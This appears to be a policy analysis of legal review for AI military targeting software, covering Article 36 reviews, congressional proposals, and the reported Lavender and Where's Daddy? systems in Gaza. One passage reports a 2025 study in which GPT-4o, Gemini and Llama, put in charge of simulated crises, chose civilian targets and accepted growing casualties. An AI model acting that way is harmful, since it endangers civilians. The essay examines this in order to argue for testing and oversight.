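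Reviewers can also approve a system with conditions. Buchan discusses Where's Daddy?, an Israeli program that tracks people marked by Lavender to their homes. Because attacking people at home endangers their families and neighbours, he says a review must require commanders to assess collateral damage carefully before attacking and to consider waiting or using a smaller weapon. For other systems, reviewers might restrict use to defence or to predictable surroundings. If no condition would be enough, the military should not use the system.

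A condition is useless if it stays in a classified file at the ministry. Buchan recommends putting conditions into the rules of engagement or operating procedures. Engineers could also build some of them into the software, for example by disabling target nominations in cities if the reviewers approved the software only for open country.

### When does an update need a new review?

Article 36 covers "new" weapons, means and methods. In Buchan's view, an existing system becomes new when it undergoes a material change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count, but a program that defends a military's own computer network would need another review if engineers modified it to attack the enemy's. He rejects the idea that states must review AI systems continuously, though Australia has said it will review autonomous weapons throughout their service.

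Buchan's rule works well when engineers can see what they have changed, but it is harder to apply to machine learning. Retraining a program on new images may leave its purpose and interface unchanged but make it worse at recognising ambulances. Nobody can tell whether that change is material without testing for such errors.

A full legal review of every update would be impractical, and might leave users with a faulty version while the lawyers reviewed its replacement. A better rule would have engineers test every new version on the same set of cases, which the supplier had never seen. They would send the program back to the lawyers if its error rate for any type of target exceeded a limit the lawyers had set in advance, or if its purpose, data sources or way of displaying results had changed. Staff would keep using the old version until the lawyers approved the new one, unless the update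 fixed a dangerous fault.

Moving targeting software to a new setting should lead to a new legal review, even if nobody has altered the code. Britain's Ministry of Defence already says that it will review a system again after any change in its "use or capability". Under that policy, moving a program from the desert to a crowded city should require another review.

### Reviewing a general-purpose language model

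A language model produces text in response to whatever a user types, so its function varies with the user far more than a missile's does. The same model might summarise informants' reports, translate an intercepted call and rank 50 buildings by military value in a single day. In its sworn statement about Grok, the Pentagon did not say which tasks of this kind the model had performed in the war with Iran.

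The model's normal or expected use is difficult to identify because the number of possible requests is practically unlimited, and two analysts who word the same question differently may get different answers. Some risky uses also look like office work. For example, if a model summarises ten reports about a house and leaves out the one that mentions children, it has affected the strike even though it did not propose a target.

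Reviewers could approve particular tasks instead of the model as a whole. They might allow a fixed version of the model to summarise reports using standard instructions, with each statement linked to its source, and test how often it leaves out signs of civilians. Ranking targets would need separate approval. The military would also have to stop staff from pasting target folders into a general chat window, because otherwise the approvals would cover only part of the model's use.

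Legal review can make a model less useful, partly because staff can no longer freely ask it unexpected questions. A commander could reasonably complain that analysts must wait weeks for permission to try a helpful new question. That complaint should usually be enough to waive the review for logistics or routine correspondence, but it is much weaker when the answer could become a reason to kill someone.

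### Can software apply the law itself?

Some developers have tried to build legal protections into targeting software. Athena AI, an Australian project from around 2020, used image recognition to identify protected people and objects, such as hospitals, and alert the operator. This is one of the easier legal tasks to automate, because the rule is fairly clear and hospitals often display an emblem.

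Even so, the program can apply the rule only to what it recognises, and it may miss a clinic that has no emblem on the roof. A hospital can also lose its protection if the enemy uses it for harmful acts and ignores a warning to stop. Proportionality would be harder still, because programmers would have to decide how many civilian deaths a given military advantage could justify. Experts who took the same survey disagreed widely about this.

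Toby Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested how language models choose targets when nobody has programmed the law into them. Drinkall put GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in charge of military decisions in 90 simulated crises across three regions, then counted how often they selected civilian and dual-use targets and how many civilian casualties they accepted. All three chose some civilian targets. Llama averaged about 3.5 such strikes per simulation, while Gemini averaged 0.9. The models also tended to accept more casualties as a crisis went on.

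The models tested are several generations older than those armed forces can use in late 2026, so the results are not a guide to the newer models. The results also do not show what would happen if a model only advised a trained officer. The method is still useful to reviewers, who could run the same scenarios on each new version. The difference between Llama and Gemini suggests that replacing one model with another should count as a material change, even if the user's screen looks the same.

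Legal software could save lawyers some time. It could compare every nomination with the no-strike list, find the relevant rule of engagement, or flag an image that is too old. The safest tools can add a warning but cannot clear a target, because a false alarm wastes only a few minutes, while a mistaken report that there are no protected sites nearby may lead the lawyer to stop looking.

A tool that only gives warnings can still do harm if people treat the absence of a warning as approval. Central Command's reported reliance on Maven to flag stale intelligence is an example. Legal software therefore needs its own review whenever its output could affect a strike, and the most important thing to measure is how often it misses something it should have caught. A program that only searches legal manuals needs a lighter check, mainly of whether the rules it cites exist and are still in force.

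### What Congress has proposed

Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons, already requires a review of certain weapon systems before the military develops and fields them. In 2026 both houses of Congress worked on extending such checks to targeting software in their versions of the annual defence act for 2027.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version would write the directive's review process into law and apply it to autonomous weapons and to AI used in targeting. Reviewers would check the design for human oversight and for risks to people who are not targets. Just Security reports that systems would then need a second, similar review and an updated legal review before fielding. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to confirm that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. Systems would also have to record the data and logic behind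 target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The same article notes that the administration wants to cut the testing office's budget by two-thirds, which would make the office's new duty hard to carry out.

The House bill would leave more to the Pentagon by ordering it to update its own policies, but it describes the software more precisely. A subcommittee's draft from May, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, names systems used for operational planning, target development, weaponeering and engagement recommendation. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change". He said human planning teams have built-in checks and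 balances because their members have different expertise, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its decision.

| | Senate committee's bill | House bill, as drafted in May |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Requirements in law | An order to update Pentagon policy within a year |
| Software covered | Autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting | The same weapons, plus AI that supports or influences decisions to use force |
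| Testing | Realistic conditions and adaptive enemies | In proportion to the risk and consequences of the mission |
| Legal review | An updated legal review | Not among the listed requirements |
| After an update | Further testing and monitoring, with a record of failures | Procedures for fielding systems rapidly after material changes, and periodic re-evaluation |

The House draft is better on updates because it recognises that a change to the software, model, data or "operational context" can be material. However, it asks for procedures to field the changed system quickly and does not say which changes should stop its use. Another section aims to put new AI systems on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. That may be enough time for security checks and automated tests, but hardly for trials with analysts. The two aims are compatible only if the Pentagon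 treats putting a model on a platform and approving it for targeting as separate decisions.

Neither version sets a maximum error rate. Two of the senators' separate bills came closer to a usable standard. Elissa Slotkin's would have allowed exceptions to a ban on certain autonomous weapons only for weapons that made no more errors than trained human operators. Adam Schiff's would have required tests with a realistic civilian presence and an assessment of how people and machines work together. Schiff's approach would be more useful for decision-support software because it could reveal whether analysts notice the program's mistakes. Just Security found that none of the Senate bills systematically required an assessment of the likely effects on civilians before a system entered service.

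Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, supports congressional oversight but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it would be hard to loosen restrictions quickly enough as the software improved. His concern is a good reason to keep specific error rates out of a statute. Congress could instead require the Pentagon to set limits for each use, report them to the armed services committees in a classified annex, and explain any increase.

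The Senate committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9 in June (Breaking Defense, 2026). The House passed its own by 216 to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On 14 July an attempt to bring the Senate bill to the floor won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed (LegiScan, 2026, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), written in mid-October, compares the bill passed by the full House with a Senate bill that still had only committee approval. Negotiators from the two chambers usually settle on a compromise text for votes in December or January. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

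## Legal review of a target nominated by software

Targeting software that passes review before use will still make mistakes, and each mistake will look to staff like any other name or address on a list. Defenders of the software say the usual safeguard still applies, because a legal adviser examines the target before anyone attacks it. The best-documented case for testing that claim is Lavender, the Israeli program that marks people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups.

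### Two accounts of Lavender

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation published by *+972 Magazine* and its sister site Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. They said that the Lavender software analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost all of them a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. The military had trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and people who resembled them scored highly. Anyone who scored above a threshold was added to a list of potential targets, which had 37,000 names at its peak.

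About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90 per cent were correct. The military then let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence. For suspected junior militants, it required them to check only that the target was a man, because the groups' military wings have no women. One officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target.

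The Israeli military (IDF, 2024; updated October 2026) describes Lavender much more modestly, as a "general-purpose database" that helps analysts organise and cross-reference existing intelligence. It says its rules forbid treating a person as a target solely because he is in the database. An analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander decides on the strike after an individual assessment. The IDF also told *The Guardian* that it does not use any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

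That denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of the data science and AI centre of the intelligence unit 8200. In footage that Abraham obtained, he described a program that scored people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He may have been talking about a different program, and he also stressed that people make the final decisions.

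Abraham's sources are anonymous, though he said in the +972 Magazine podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that he wants at least three sources for a claim that rests only on testimony. *The Guardian* ran a similar story, but Fortune (2024) notes that *+972* had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper, so the second report adds little independent confirmation. The two sides may also be describing different things, the military its rules and the officers what they did in the first weeks of a war. The rules could have required an independent examination of every name while commanders told officers to skip it for junior militants.

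### One nomination in three stages

*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf 2025) uses the press account as an illustration, without assuming that it is accurate. It separates the stages at which a civilian can be targeted by mistake. Staff decide which class of people they may lawfully attack (legal qualification), then which individuals belong to that class (classification), and then where a listed person is and whether the person found there is the one listed (identification and location). Wolf argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies at every stage, because carelessness at one can undo careful work at another.

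Suppose a program like Lavender rates a man 85 when the threshold is 80. He drives an ambulance for Gaza's civil defence service and bought his phone from a neighbour who belonged to Hamas. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes flagged civil defence workers and people using an operative's old phone.

The driver does not belong to Hamas's military wing and takes no part in the fighting, so he is not a lawful target, even if a Hamas-run ministry pays his salary. But a source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If so, the program was trained to identify a wider group than the law allows anyone to attack.

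Wolf thinks people probably decided which class to attack without help from Lavender, so the software did not affect this stage. The training data is a reason to doubt that the software was so separate from that decision, because whoever labels an example as "operative" or "civilian" is applying a legal definition, possibly with no lawyer present. The reviewing lawyer therefore needs to compare the definition of the class with the instructions that the labellers followed.

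The reported accuracy has the same problem. Abraham writes in one place that the 90 per cent referred to "affiliation with Hamas" and in another that the remaining 10 per cent were not in its military wing. These tests differ: a policeman on the Hamas payroll might count as a success under the first and an error under the second. A lawyer who is told that the software is "90 per cent accurate" should ask what the checkers counted as correct.

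Some facts about a person, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group, can make him a lawful target. Others, which Wolf calls proxy features, only tend to go with membership. Nobody has published Lavender's features, but a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200 describes a similar machine and gives examples such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Civilians who have fled their homes in a war may also change phones and move often.

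Weak proxies can add up to strong evidence. In an example of Wolf's, a person with all ten suspicious features has a 90 per cent probability of being a militant, and someone with nine has perhaps an 80 per cent probability. The lawyer cannot judge the driver's rating from the number 85 alone, and needs to know which features produced it and see the dated reports behind them. If most of the score comes from calls to militants, and those calls stopped in the month when he bought the phone, his neighbour probably made them.

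Evidence in the man's favour may be missing from the file. A program that searches for people who resemble militants may not display an ambulance station's shift roster, for example, so an analyst has to look for such evidence separately and record the results.

The lawyer should also ask what the rating measures. It might be a probability, in which case about 15 of every 100 people rated 85 are not militants. Or it might only be a ranking, which would mean that the driver looks more like a militant than someone rated 84, but would not show how many people with either rating are civilians. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reported that Israel routinely ran its targeting systems with confidence levels as low as 80 per cent. If that figure is a probability, one in five people at that level is wrongly identified as a militant.

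The error rate has to come from cases like the one under review, at the threshold in use that day. Wolf explains that if staff accept only people who match the profile completely, they will select few civilians but miss many militants, and that a lower threshold will select more of each. A senior officer told Abraham that on days when they ran out of targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that when the military defined an operative more broadly, the program nominated police and civil defence staff. An accuracy check done at a higher threshold does not measure the error rate among the people added by a lower one.

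According to Abraham's sources, the tracking program Where's Daddy? alerted staff when a man marked as a target entered his family's home. One source said that Palestinians constantly changed phones during the war, and that a man might give his to a friend or his wife. Officers sometimes struck a house when the target was not there, because they had not checked his location in real time. Before a strike on a home, the lawyer needs to know whether the software located the man or only a phone, how old the last reading is, and whether anybody has seen him.

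Errors accumulate over the stages. If the classification and the location are each right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, a militant will be where the staff expect one in only 81 of 100 strikes.

### The argument that a lawyer still reviews every target

Mimran and Dahan (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, reply that the 20-second check comes very early in the process. A suggestion from Lavender then goes to a "target room", where legal advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers examine it and sometimes reject it. On this view, it makes no legal difference that a machine nominated the target, because the same rules apply, the lawyer asks the same questions, and a bad nomination fails for the same reasons.

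Software might improve target nominations. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why a program must mistakenly select more civilians than human analysts do. The senior officer who used Lavender told Abraham that he trusted it more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago".

But the argument holds only if every target reaches a lawyer who sees evidence independent of the software, has time to study it, and is willing and able to disagree.

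Public evidence does not establish that every target reached a lawyer. Mimran and Dahan describe the target room as existing practice, but they also recommend that its examinations take place "without exceptions", which may mean they were unsure whether there were any. The military's own account lists legal considerations among those a commander weighs and rules out strikes on whole categories of target without individual assessment, but it does not say that a lawyer examines each target. By contrast, the senior officer quoted by Abraham said of the houses they bombed, "We didn't go through them one by one". Under Israel's 2015 account, a planned strike needs a legal opinion, but it is unclear whether the military would treat a strike on a home soon after a phone alert as planned.

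Even when a lawyer sees the folder, it may contain only one source. The rating, the phone records behind it and an analyst's summary of those records look like three pieces of evidence, but all of them are wrong if the phone belonged to somebody else. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, add that a polished interface makes it hard to see where information came from or how good it is.

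A former American intelligence analyst said that the database of potential targets in Iran contained records nobody had reviewed for years, although the rules required a check every three to five years. A lawyer who compared a nomination with such a record might find that they agreed only because the software had used the same record.

Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that once a program turns raw data into a finished target profile, the person approving it cannot understand the context well enough to make a legal assessment. She is right that approving a target does not mean its legality has been assessed. But her claim is too general, because an analyst who can open the intercepts, ask for new drone footage and question people who know the neighbourhood can recover much of the context.

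Legal review of a target nominated by software takes time. Woodcock and Dorsey say the Pentagon aspires to 1,000 targets an hour, a rate that would give five lawyers 18 seconds for each. In Gaza, however, the shortage of time was partly a choice. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) suggests that Lavender's output could be a useful start if the military employed enough analysts to examine every person on the list. Spending half an hour on each of 37,000 people would take 18,500 hours. If 100 analysts worked 12-hour shifts, they could finish in about 15 days, which is a serious commitment but a small fraction of the war's length.

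One of Abraham's sources defended the decision not to make that commitment, saying of junior militants that "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it." Wolf accepts that a military may consider manpower and time when it decides which precautions are feasible. But it must weigh them against the number of civilians the precaution would save, which could be large when one nomination in ten is wrong.

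### Would the lawyer disagree with the machine?

Automation bias could weaken the review even if the lawyer has enough time and faces no pressure. A lawyer who sees "85, militant" at the top of a file may read everything below it as confirmation. Woodcock and Dorsey expect people to defer most readily when a system presents its output with high confidence or institutional authority. Mimran and Dahan, who defend the target room, concede that the bias is hard to avoid in intense fighting.

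Abraham's sources said that the military in effect asked them to treat Lavender's conclusions as an order, which is a more direct influence than bias. Training people to be sceptical would not help much if their superiors had told them to accept the result.

Lawyers ordinarily ask for specific facts about a proposed target. This may work less well when software nominated the target, because the operator may be able to say only that the score was high.

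Experiments could measure how often military lawyers catch a program's errors, but the legal literature has few numbers. An article in the legal magazine *JUSTICE* (2026) cites a 2017 review from a medical informatics journal that relates automation bias to how hard a machine's output is to verify. A rating built from hundreds of features would presumably be among the hardest to verify. Wolf calls the share of errors that a human reviewer catches the "detection rate" and expects it to depend on time, training, working hours and how understandable the system is, but he does not estimate it. Neither Wolf nor Woodcock and Dorsey cite a test on lawyers.

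An armed force could fairly easily extend the planted-error tests used on analysts to its lawyers. It might give two groups of lawyers the same 40 target folders, ten of which contain an error, and show the program's rating to only one group. If the lawyers who don't see the rating catch six errors on average and the others catch three, the rating has halved the detection rate. The four errors that both groups miss would reflect the difficulty of the files.

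### What a weak check lets through

Suppose a program nominates 1,000 people as targets and 100 of the nominations are wrong. A reviewer who catches 30 per cent of the errors rejects 30 of these people and lets 70 through. If the reviewer approves all the correct nominations, the final list has 970 names. Reviewing every target has then reduced the error rate only from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent.

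A reviewer who caught 80 per cent of the 100 errors would let 20 through. But if greater suspicion also led the same reviewer to reject one real militant in ten, the military would lose 90 lawful targets. The check that Lavender's users described rejects only women, so it would remove almost no lawful targets, but it would also miss every man among the 100 errors, including the ambulance driver.

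Staff might prefer to check a sample. Suppose they thoroughly investigate 60 nominations chosen at random and find no mistakes. If the true error rate were 5 per cent, the chance of all 60 being correct would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6 per cent. Staff can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 5 per cent, but it could still be 3 per cent, which would mean 30 wrong names in 1,000.

A lawyer also cannot be sure from a clean sample that the next target is correctly identified. An overall error rate averages easy cases, such as a man whom several intercepts place in a rocket unit, with hard ones, such as a man with a second-hand phone. Most of the errors may be among the hard cases, and a random sample of 60 might include only two or three of them.

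Lavender's reported sample was bigger. If staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the true rate was probably between 7 and 14 per cent. A Lieber Institute article infers that the program may have misidentified thousands of civilians, and 10 per cent of the 37,000 people on the list would be 3,700. This estimate applies the same error rate to the whole list, and would be too low if the list grew because officers lowered the threshold. One early sample also cannot reveal later faults. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, found no indication of a process to correct the model while it was in use.

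Some officers treated the sample as a substitute for checking individuals. One told Abraham that even without knowing whether the machine was right about a person, "you know that statistically it's fine". The officer had a point, because any identification can be wrong, even an experienced analyst's. But the duty to verify applies to each attack, and an average accuracy rate doesn't show whether ten more minutes with the driver's file would have revealed a mistake.

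### Requirements for each nomination

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, warn that programs presented as mere aids can constrain or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions. They want militaries, regulators and engineers to address these systems as well as autonomous weapons. *JUSTICE* says a commander should start from the sensor data, the dates and times of images, and the intercepted communications. Mimran and Dahan ask for separate approval by another authority in the chain of command, and for explanations that operators can use to question a system's suggestion.

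The table adds several measures that follow from the failures described above. The times are rough assumptions.

| Requirement | What it would catch | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the underlying sources and their dates | Old images, and calls made by a phone's previous owner | A few minutes per target if the software links to the sources, perhaps hours if it does not |
| Corroboration from a source the program did not use | Mistaken identity, errors in shared data, a target who is not at home | From half an hour to several days |
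| A written reason for each approval or objection | Approvals that rest on the score alone | Two or three minutes per target |
| A limit on the number of targets per shift | Errors that a hurried reviewer would miss | Some lawful targets wait or escape |
| Training on files with planted errors | Excessive trust in the program, and lawyers who rarely disagree with it | A few days a year for each lawyer |
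| Power to suspend a faulty class of nominations | The same error in the next hundred files | Minutes to impose, but possibly days without those nominations |

Corroboration would probably catch the most errors, but it is the slowest measure, so commanders will want to reserve it for important targets. Abraham's sources said that the Israeli military did roughly this, using officers' time on senior commanders and relying on Lavender for junior militants. But preventing mistaken identity requires more corroboration for junior militants than for senior commanders, whom intelligence agencies may have followed for years. The senior officer said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war, so Lavender's estimate may have been nearly all the evidence there was.

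Writing down the reason for approving a target takes little effort and gives the lawyer a simple test. If the lawyer cannot give a reason without mentioning the software's score, the nomination needs more evidence. "Two intercepts this month, and an analyst has matched the voice" is a reason to approve. Reviewers could later use the same records to check whether lawyers ever object, and to what.

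If each review takes half an hour, five lawyers on duty at all times can review 240 targets a day. A commander who receives 1,000 nominations a day would have to add lawyers, choose the most valuable targets or accept a shorter review knowing what it will miss. This limit need not delay a strike on a rocket crew that is about to fire, because observers can see what the crew is doing without relying on the software's rating.

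Training should teach lawyers both the law and how the program fails. *JUSTICE* recommends that commanders learn to recognise anomalies through simulations and gain a working knowledge of which data the system uses and how it weighs them. Lawyers could take the same course. A lawyer who knows that the program relies heavily on phone contacts will ask early on who has been using the phone.

A lawyer's objection to one name does not correct the fault that produced it. If lawyers find three ambulance drivers in a week whose ratings came from second-hand phones, somebody should suspend all nominations that rest mainly on phone contacts until engineers have investigated. Having a second team re-check a random sample of approved names each day would help to find such faults. If 7 per cent of the approved names are wrong, and the team recognises the errors it sees, the chance of finding none in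 a sample of 60 is only about 1 per cent. At half an hour each, the re-checks would take 30 hours of analysts' time, compared with 500 hours for all 1,000 nominations. Analysts should finish them before the strikes, because afterwards they can protect only the people on the next list.

Commanders may resist giving a lawyer the power to halt hundreds of nominations at once, when American legal advisers cannot now halt even a single strike. As a compromise, the lawyer could suspend the nominations immediately, and the commander could lift the suspension by giving a written reason.
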